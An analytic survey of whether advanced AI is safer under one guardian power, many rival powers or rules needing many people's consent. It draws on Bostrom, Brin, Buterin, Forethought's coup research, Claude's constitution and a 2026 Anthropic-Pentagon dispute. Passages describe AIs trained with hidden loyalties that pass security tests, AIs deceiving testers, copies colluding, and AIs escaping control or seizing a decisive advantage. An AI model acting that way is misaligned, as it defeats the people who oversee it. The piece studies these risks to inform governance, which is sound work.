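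Policing within countries is not enough. If one release of a virus could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk, so somebody would have to force it to do so. In type 2a, the danger comes from the states themselves. A world authority could order them to dismantle their weapons and then inspect them, or keep its own arsenal in case one of them cheated. Bostrom doubts that states would disarm without such an authority. During the Cold War, both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear annihilation, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

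Even a perfectly coordinated world could suffer a type 0 disaster, because everyone would agree to go ahead without seeing the danger. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. A guardian could make the same sort of mistake.

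Bostrom considers less drastic remedies but finds that each covers only some of the dangers. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective technology would help, but it might only buy time. Secrecy fails if others can make the same discovery. He also doubts that the world can safely wait for a dangerous discovery before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and the discovery, once published, might leave only days or hours to respond. One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, although a future tyrant could then switch it on.

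The argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom says that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether it outweighs the dangers of surveillance and world government. One danger is that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the government might never let anyone try an alternative. The argument also does not require the guardian to be democratic, since a superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would suffice.

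### AI projects as draws from the urn

AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* applies the hypothesis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The world could suddenly become vulnerable if individuals gained access to much more computing power and unsafe AGI was much easier to build than safe AGI. Machine-learning researchers' tradition of openness would make this more likely, because it spreads knowledge quickly.

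The same reasoning can apply to a handful of large developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. One reader replied that the paper had overlooked an important advantage of merging. Any project might build a misaligned system, so having fewer projects lowers the chance that at least one does. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the risk of at least one is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five. A single project could also inspect each system carefully and use the aligned ones for safety research before building another.

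More projects mean more chances of a misaligned system, but this matters only if aligned systems cannot contain it. One reader thought they probably could not, because humans are easy to kill and to threaten. Hadshar and Davidson responded that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment, and that one responsible project might rescue the rest by sharing its solution or by giving governments convincing evidence of the danger. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment. If one success is enough, five independent projects have a 92% chance of a good outcome, compared with 40% for a single project. If every project has to succeed, the chance with five is only 1%. Davidson expected one success to be enough for the next few years, but accepted that this could easily change once AI could design world-ending weapons.

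Theft raises a similar issue, because a thief needs to steal a dangerous model only once, so the least secure project sets the level of security for all of them. The same reader supposed that hackers would have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, they might have to divide their efforts and have only a 33% chance against each, but their chance of at least one success would be about 70%. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep the hackers' chance down to about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson think either arrangement could be more secure, because a single national project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

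Part of the disagreement is about what counts as centralisation. For Hadshar and Davidson, it means that only one project trains the most advanced models. Their critic would also include a regulator that decided who could train which models and how. If such a regulator could stop any developer, a country could have a guardian and keep its competing firms. But merging all the Western projects would not create a guardian for the world, because China would still have its own.

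### Why wide distribution may not be stable

Writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd extends the argument to a world in which most people have powerful AI. He argues that such a world would have no stable balance of power. He also claims that secure power would make most of the people who held it better, but his case against wide distribution does not depend on that claim.

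Herd contrasts AI with firearms. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power. An AI that can invent weapons and build better AI is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. The AI's owner could secretly use it to make a stronger AI, then use that one to develop an attack nobody had prepared for. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, even peaceful owners have a reason to strike before somebody else does. The most vicious owners would have an advantage because they would be willing to use the most destructive methods.

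Defenders would need a defense against every such attack in advance, from viruses tailored to particular people to tiny assassin drones. Herd doubts they could keep this up as technology advanced. He thinks mutual deterrence might work during a transition but not indefinitely, because new weapons would keep appearing and an accident or betrayal would eventually happen.

Somebody would therefore have to stop people from building superweapons and stronger AI. As computers and factories became smaller and more efficient, people could hide them underground, underwater or in space, so the authorities would have to watch almost everything. Whoever ran this surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution is meant to prevent. Power would also be concentrated if a few leaders kept the strongest AI while everybody else had weaker versions. Leaders strong enough to stop every superweapon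 could probably crush any opposition too.

Herd thinks several parties might be able to run the surveillance together, using encryption and AI systems that anyone could verify, which would answer questions about security but keep everything else private. He hopes something like this will work, but finds existing proposals for a stable distribution of power badly underdeveloped.

If he is right that the first attacker would probably win, a world of many powers might soon have a single, particularly ruthless ruler anyway. Herd expects the leading projects to sabotage their rivals. He finds only one lasting contest between near-equals fairly plausible, between the United States and China, because nuclear weapons would deter each from sabotaging the other.

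He thinks concentrated power is risky. He estimates a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome if one of the individuals most likely to gain control of AGI did so, though he stresses that this is very uncertain. He thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. His argument excludes today's openly available models, whose spread he thinks probably makes the world safer. If misalignment were not a concern, he would be undecided about the spread of more powerful models. He would prefer that nobody build such AI until people have better plans and understand it better, and he favours concentration only because he doubts they will wait.

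## The case for many powers that check one another

A guardian strong enough to prevent every disaster is also strong enough to ignore anyone who tells it that it's wrong. People who prefer many powers worry most about this. They expect any holder of power to eventually make a terrible mistake or abuse its position, and they want others to have the strength and a motive to stop it.

### Ambition against ambition

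The classic statement of the idea is *Federalist No. 51*, an essay that James Madison published in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the people it governs, and must then be made to control itself. He saw elections as the main control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

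As a precaution, Madison wanted to give the officials of each branch of government the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. A president who vetoes a bill to protect his own powers may also protect the public, even if he cares nothing for it. The arrangement can therefore work without virtuous officials, but it requires that no branch depend on another for its appointment or pay, and that none be much stronger than the rest. Madison expected the legislature to dominate in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses.

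The rival branches Madison describes all work under one constitution, though, and together they form a single government that can overrule any citizen. A singleton could have the same checks inside it. His argument is a good reason to divide power, but it doesn't show that the world is safer with several sovereign powers and no constitution above them.

### Faults that only rivals can see

The American science-fiction writer David Brin applied similar reasoning to society as a whole. His book *The Transparent Society* (1998) compares two cities with cameras everywhere. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anyone can, and police headquarters has cameras inside too. Brin expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, so he cared mainly about who could look through them. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon is closer to the first city.

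Brin wants rival powers mainly because people are bad at seeing their own errors. In *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay on the website of the think tank IEET, he writes that logic and scientific self-doubt might cut a person's errors by half, or even by a factor of a hundred, but that everyone would still be deluded about something. Rivals don't share a ruler's wish to be right, and they gain by pointing out the ruler's mistakes. Brin calls this *reciprocal accountability* and sees it in markets, science, democracy, courts and sport.

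Suppose a ruler has overlooked a dangerous error, and each of four rivals has an even chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, all four will miss it only about 6% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, four rivals are no better than one, and they will all miss the error half the time. The argument therefore depends on the rivals differing from one another. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin accordingly asks for "diversity of types, designs and minds".

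In January, Brin (2026) also made a much stronger claim, that competition of this kind is "really the only method that ever tamed human predators". His own examples suggest that it rarely works alone. Lawyers compete before a judge and athletes before a referee, and neither can simply overrule the official.

### What a bad singleton would lack

Bostrom sees real advantages in a singleton but also explains what the world would lose by having one. When one state among many stagnates or ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, intervene or invade. Some of its people may leave. Foreign technology gradually gets in, and more successful societies give reformers and revolutionaries something to copy. Bostrom points out that none of these protections would exist under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

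Rivals give a badly governed country a chance of recovery but don't guarantee it. Around three million people left East Germany for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the regime collapsed in 1989, partly because its citizens could see how much better West Germans lived. But North Korea has had a far richer and freer neighbour for decades, and its regime is still in power.

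According to Bostrom, a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders. This could preserve different ideas and ways of life, but only as long as the singleton allowed it. He also thinks surveillance and mind control might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge forever.

The protections that Bostrom describes work slowly, so they help only when others can contain the harm. Emigration and foreign competition can counter a state that impoverishes its own people over forty years, but not one that releases a deadly virus.

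### The dangers of a single AI project

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, applies the argument to AI in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025). She accepts that a world of many AIs has serious dangers, including the spread of biological weapons and constant takeover attempts. She says these are hard to weigh against the dangers of a single project, but thinks people have given the single project's dangers too little attention.

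A single project would be a *single point of failure*. One accident there could cause a catastrophe, and thieves and extortionists would have an obvious target. Duettmann also expects a vicious struggle inside the organisation, because whoever reached the top would have ultimate power, and ruthless people tend to win such contests. People compete for the top jobs at rival AI companies too, but the winner gains less power if other companies can still resist.

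She thinks a single project would also test its AI less thoroughly. Users have often found flaws in released models that the companies' extensive testing had missed. An AI that was trying to deceive its makers could also fool one team of testers more easily than many independent ones. Letting more people examine models early should therefore catch more problems, although it also lets attackers look for them. That risk is worth taking for flaws that developers can fix after someone exploits them, but not if the first successful attack would be a catastrophe.

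Hanson warned that people would see an attempt to build a guardian as an act of war. Duettmann similarly worries that rival countries might strike first. Having several projects makes such an attack less tempting only if none seems close to winning.

### More than one attempt at alignment

Having many AIs of roughly equal power would make it less important to get a guardian right the first time, because developers could learn from the first one's faults before building the second and third. Advocates of a multipolar world consider this a great advantage, because engineers rarely solve a hard problem without trial and error. For example, researchers in 2015 had never seen a modern language model and would probably have failed to align one. Practising on earlier, weaker models let them develop methods that worked fairly well.

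Having many AIs might also reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. If a company would lose only some customers by coming second, it can be more careful.

Some of the AIs would still turn out badly, but well-behaved ones might contain them, much as societies survive with a minority of criminals. Suppose there are nine equally powerful AIs, each with a 20% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned majority can always restrain the rest. If the failures are independent, the chance of a misaligned majority is about 2%, compared with a 20% risk from a single AI. But if one misaligned AI is enough to ruin the world, the risk with nine is 87%.

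This argument therefore requires that defence is not much harder than attack and that no AI pulls far ahead of the others. It also requires that the AIs don't all share a hidden flaw, as they might if their developers copied one another's training methods.

Even a majority of good AIs might not last, because the evolutionary pressure that worries Bostrom could slowly favour AIs that spend nothing on helping people. AIs might also change their values as they learned from one another. Developers could correct some of this in later models, but only if they noticed it and the older models couldn't stop them.

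### AIs that police AIs

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), Brin argues that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that lies or cheats, so other AIs will have to do it, and he doesn't want to leave that to chance. He thinks most people imagine AI as the property of a few big companies and governments, as a swarm of programs that copy themselves everywhere, or as one supreme machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and says none of them offers a way to hold AIs accountable.

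Instead, he wants a limited number of separate AIs of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity. A clever AI might forge a purely digital ID, so each would keep what he calls a "Soul Kernel" in one piece of hardware, even if it did most of its work elsewhere. Anyone could contact that hardware to check which AI they were dealing with. People, companies and other AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. Less capable programs would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that exposed another's misconduct might earn extra memory or computing power.

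Brin (2026) argues in *AIlien Minds* that tight control of AIs is no substitute for powers that check one another, because if people restrict or isolate AIs, the ones that escape will be the ancestors of all later ones. This would happen only if the escaped AIs could survive and copy themselves, and most of the hardware they would need belongs to companies that could switch it off.

The futurist Michael Anissimov objected to an earlier version of Brin's proposal, arguing that AIs might not care about an invitation to join human society. The instincts that make people want to belong evolved over millions of years, and an AI wouldn't have them unless somebody put them there. A writer for the Foresight Institute agreed, but argued that the plan doesn't depend on gratitude, because belonging to a civilisation has such great advantages that an AI would have no other rational choice. This argument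 is persuasive if the AI needs things from others, but much less so if it could simply take them. Brin's proposal therefore depends on AIs having similar strength even more than Madison's depended on equal branches.

It is also hard to say what counts as one AI. A thousand copies of the same model could hold a thousand registrations, yet they would have the same faults and might protect each other instead of informing on each other. When an AI does harm, it may be hard to establish which one was responsible. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider this a harder legal question than who should be liable. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, they propose a legal framework, the "Algorithmic Corporation", to make AI agents identifiable and accountable. With such a legal identity, a court could identify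 which AI to punish, but copies of the same model would still think alike.

### Giving defenders access

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wants to spread powerful AI as widely as possible. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and says that people from such backgrounds often fear the concentration of power more than its spread. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls broad access the best way to help defenders secure their own sites. A hospital that can use a leading model, for example, can look for weaknesses in its computers before criminals find them.

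Brin describes a worldwide scramble this spring after Anthropic's model Mythos proved able to find security flaws very quickly. Some people hoped to fix the flaws and others to exploit them. Broad access to such a model helps if defenders fix flaws faster than attackers use them. A bank with a large security team might manage this, but a small hospital might not have anyone to install the fixes.

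Naam thinks several competing companies with private models are already much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models reduce the danger of a monopoly further. He doesn't think everybody needs the same model. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check other developers' AIs.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam argues that those who want a singleton bear the burden of proof. He writes that the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. He expects accidents and misuse in a world of many AIs, but says the overwhelming majority of technologies, from the printing press to the mobile phone, have improved life overall despite causing some harm.

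The history is less clear than he suggests. The worst tyrants of the last century had almost total power at home, but they ruled in a world of several great powers. Rival states did destroy Nazi Germany, with enormous loss of life, but they didn't stop Stalin from killing millions of his own citizens. This record supports dividing power within countries more strongly than dividing it among them. The good records of past technologies and past mavericks are also weak evidence about catastrophes larger than any that have happened. One of Naam's readers made a similar point by asking him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

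Naam says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, so his disagreement with Bostrom is partly about how dangerous the technology is. But a model could also create that risk just by helping a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual design a virus.

### Defence without a ruler

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes this danger seriously but doesn't want a guardian to deal with it. His strategy is called *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's summary of his January 2025 post, the aim is to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, rather than those that concentrate it.

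Better defences are meant to change which threats a single failure can turn into a catastrophe. If every building had air filters that removed viruses, a terrorist with an engineered disease would infect far fewer people, and there would be less reason to watch everyone in case one of them was a terrorist. Nor could the owner of a filter use it to conquer anybody. But many defences can also help an aggressor. A program that finds security holes is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and a missile shield could make its owner more willing to attack.

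Buterin's strategy depends on defence keeping up with attack. Herd doubts that defenders could prepare for every new weapon, and for some weapons there may be no good defence. The strategy could still reduce the number of threats that call for drastic measures.

Defensive technology does little about a company or government that becomes too strong for everyone else. Buterin took up that problem in his essay *Balance of Power* at the end of 2025. According to MEXC's *Why Vitalik Buterin Says Ethereum Must Fight “Soulless” Centralization*, he fears "Big Business", "Big Government" and "Big Mob", and argues that the checks that once kept them in balance have broken down this century. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes one of his remedies, which is to build tools that work with a company's platform without its permission. For example,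 an app could let people read a social network's posts without using the network's own website. They could then avoid some of the company's control without losing touch with their friends on the network. Buterin also proposes "mandatory diffusion", which would force leaders to share some of what gives them their advantage.

The most recent part of Buterin's case concerns AI companies that consider themselves responsible. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which companies that care about alignment race as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same as the openly domineering plan of those who want America to win the AI race, because in both, a group that is sure of its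 own goodness tries to get a powerful weapon before anyone else.

Buterin objects that a group racing for a decisive lead may have opponents who are just as sincere. He suspects that in most conflicts, both sides have good reasons to believe they are right. He therefore asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. A race for a decisive lead fails this test, because if every group that trusted itself joined, all would be in greater danger. Debate passes it, because good arguments are more useful to people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone.

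Buterin's argument is strong against groups that assume they deserve to win, but it leaves open what a careful company should do if careless ones keep racing. He claims only medium confidence in his view.

### Who makes the rivals obey?

An old objection to Brin is that he takes working checks and balances for granted and never says how to build them. He partly admits this. In the WIRED essay, he declines to design the courts or police procedures for AIs. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) also concedes that "some entity has to create the regulations", because competition soon breaks down without them. This seems to require a guardian after all. If the entity can overrule every competitor, the world is unipolar, but if it can't, the strongest competitors can ignore its rules.

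The best reply is that rivals can enforce many rules themselves. In Brin's scheme, people and companies refuse to deal with an unregistered AI to protect themselves, without anyone having to order a boycott, and the refusal can spread faster than a parliament can pass a law. The rule-maker then needs only enough authority to set the rules, because the competitors enforce them. Madison's answer also helps, since the rule-makers can themselves be divided into branches with opposing interests.

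Software engineers have built small systems on similar principles. Duettmann gives the example of seL4, the core of a computer operating system. Each program running on it can reach only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one program gains very little else. Mathematical proofs confirm this separation, and autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. However, the programs can't change seL4 itself, while powerful states and AIs might be able to change the rules or hardware meant to restrain them.

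Duettmann also hopes AI could make agreements easier to keep. Personal AIs could find people with compatible interests, negotiate for them, and make the resulting agreements easier to enforce. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied programs that can read each other's code. If one program can verify that another will keep its side of a bargain, the two may cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't. Rival governments might use such programs to escape an arms race without a ruler above them, but each would need proof that the other was running the code it had shown.

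None of this forces a much stronger power to take part. A boycott works only on someone who needs to trade, and a treaty only on someone who fears the consequences of breaking it. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, observes that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, which limits the danger of coups and permanent dictatorships, but superintelligence could create such an advantage. He doubts that a world where everyone has a powerful personal AI would arise automatically, but thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced. That process would have to start while the rivals were still close enough in strength to hold each other to it.

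## The case for requiring many people's consent, whatever the number of powers

Some researchers care less about the number of powers than about how many people must agree before any power can do something terrible. A world government might be safe if its police would refuse to carry out a massacre, while ten rival states might all be dangerous if their armies obeyed every order.

### Why rulers need other people

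Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Workers went on strike across the country, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

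Refusal does not always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government removed him, and the army crushed the protests in June under other commanders.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If the plotters can replace each commander who refuses with one other person, who is just as likely to obey, the chance rises to 66%. If one AI model runs all ten units and every copy makes the same decision, the chance is 80%. Requiring consent therefore protects people best when those who can refuse think differently from one another and are hard to replace.

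### What AI could change

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in April 2025. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and they identify three developments that would make a coup easier.

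One risk is AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. A president with an army of obedient robots would not have to persuade any soldiers to join a coup. Armed forces might be wary of such weapons but could rush to adopt them for fear of falling behind a rival. Even without robots, AI officials could spy on opponents, censor the news and spread propaganda. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. After the coup, the ruler could replace even the people who had helped, so the new regime might be more stable than any earlier dictatorship.

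Another is *hidden loyalty*, which someone plants in an AI during training. The head of an AI company could tell AI staff to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could do the same to its successors. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once in service. The danger is greatest if AI has already replaced the company's human researchers, because nobody would be left to notice.

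The third is *exclusive access to powerful capabilities*. A few officials might have the only AI that could plan a military campaign better than any general or break into any computer. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough for a coup. Anthropic and OpenAI already have models that outsiders cannot use, although there is no public evidence that anyone could seize a country with them.

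Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects set rules against misuse, enforce them by technical means, and audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI. A rule might, for example, require military AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, whoever gave them. Sharing the best systems with several groups would prevent exclusive access, so a parliament might have as capable an adviser as the president. But it would also give more people dangerous skills, which is what supporters of a guardian fear.

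Finally, they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this makes a coup harder depends on how the government divides the work among them. Suppose five suppliers each have a 30% chance of agreeing to an illegitimate demand. If each runs a different part of the army and the plotters need them all, the chance that all five agree is about 0.2%. If any one of them can do the whole job, the plotters need only one to agree, and the chance that at least one does is 83%.

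### Claude as one of the "many hands"

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company wants its AI, Claude, to have. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have always needed to seize power illegitimately. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

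Claude therefore has to judge what is legitimate. Askell and colleagues suggest asking whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, such as an election or a better product, or by fraud or force. Claude should also consider whether courts, voters and the press can still check that power, and whether its holder is acting openly. The document completely forbids helping with the most flagrant attempts to seize power illegitimately and leaves other cases to Claude's judgement. If Claude becomes convinced that helping one group gain enormous power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

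The document does not ask Claude to fight a coup. Its absolute prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. This limits the harm if Claude wrongly decides that a lawful government is illegitimate, but it also means whoever controls the training could produce a new version that no longer refuses.

The legal commentary *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls the encouragement of refusal the most striking part of Claude's constitution. A critic writing for Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting their ruler's power, and this one does not set out to limit Anthropic's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that the document does not settle who is in charge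 of amending it.

A bigger difficulty is that millions of copies of Claude share the same training. A false story that persuades one copy may persuade them all, and Askell and colleagues warn that the model's errors can repeat across conversations. An army of ten thousand robots running one model would have something close to a single conscience. If the model refused reliably, this would be an advantage, because plotters could not look for a more obedient copy the way they can look for a more obedient general. But they could divide the work so that each copy saw only a harmless-looking part, or they could use a different model. Anthropic has some specialised models that do not fully fit the document.

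### When a supplier refused

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how easily a government can replace a supplier that refuses. The dispute was over contract terms and involved no attempted coup. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

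Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude, so the department was objecting to a written promise. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

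Anthropic had seemed to be in a strong position. A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how much they depended on it. However, OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputes whether the contract prevents these uses.

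The department then made sure that no single company would be so important again. On 1 May, it signed agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The department said one purpose was to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. By June, it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. A government lawyer said the department intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

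Davidson and colleagues recommend having several suppliers to prevent coups, but in this case having several made one company's refusal easier to overcome. The switch did have drawbacks. Scientific American predicted that staff would keep checking for the kinds of mistakes Claude made while its replacement made different ones, and that the most expert users would suffer most. Such difficulties give a supplier some bargaining power, but only until the replacement is ready.

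The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She said the department was free to choose another supplier but had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

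On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

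The government has a serious argument against letting a supplier control how the military uses its AI. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon says that it will not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Nobody elected Anthropic, and if every army depended on one company's AI, that company's veto would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. Amodei answered that Anthropic's limits covered broad areas of use and did not interfere with operational decisions.

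The dispute does not show what would happen if most suppliers, or most of their staff, refused to help with something plainly illegal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but both companies still signed agreements with the department. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other suppliers are now more afraid to refuse, their decisions have become less independent.

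### Whether to merge the Western projects

Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought study of merging the Western AI projects weighs the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merged companies would no longer race one another, although teams inside the project still might. But competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell products that customers trust. Regulation could restrain the more harmful racing without a merger.

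The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before building superintelligence. But a large project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. If the American government justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might also find it politically difficult to pause.

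A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to spend on security and probably more help from the government. But if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think merging would do more to secure dangerous models against ordinary thieves than against China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

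Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging AI projects chiefly because of its effect on power. Merging would remove the rivals best able to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best AI to everybody else. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the two would be less able to check each other. Its leaders could reverse any policy of keeping internal checks or letting many companies adapt and sell its models, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make such a project obey its own checks once it had enormous power.

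They conclude only tentatively against merging, call the question very unclear, and list several ways they could be wrong. Separate projects might be impossible to secure or regulate well, or China might lack the computing power to speed up in response. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power for even a modest reduction in that risk.

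Dividing power among separate companies does not guarantee that a coup would require many people's consent. If each company's chief executive could stage a coup alone, three companies would mean three possible plotters. Three companies would be safer than one only if the other two could notice and stop an attempt.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one version they like, a central project would train and test the basic models but have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In another, companies would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. Both require more than one organisation's consent for the most dangerous steps, but both also depend heavily on the US government doing its job well.

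### If the first project becomes a world government

A project's internal rules would matter even more if the project ended up ruling everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this might happen. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. The AGI might then begin *recursive self-improvement*, doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. If this went fast enough, the project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It might build an army, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

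A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could watch it and take control by force. A government's project would be harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. An international project would face fewer such threats, since its members might include every country in the chip supply chain.

The note argues that this outcome, if it is a real possibility, strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments. Boards of directors have no record of governing countries well, and if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It argues for this coalition over a global democracy partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good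 way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

Allocating votes would also need care. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens or raising children with robots. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The note therefore suggests giving each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes. The agreement would expire after some years so that the members could design something better with AI's help. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances of their independence, to make them less likely to attack the project.

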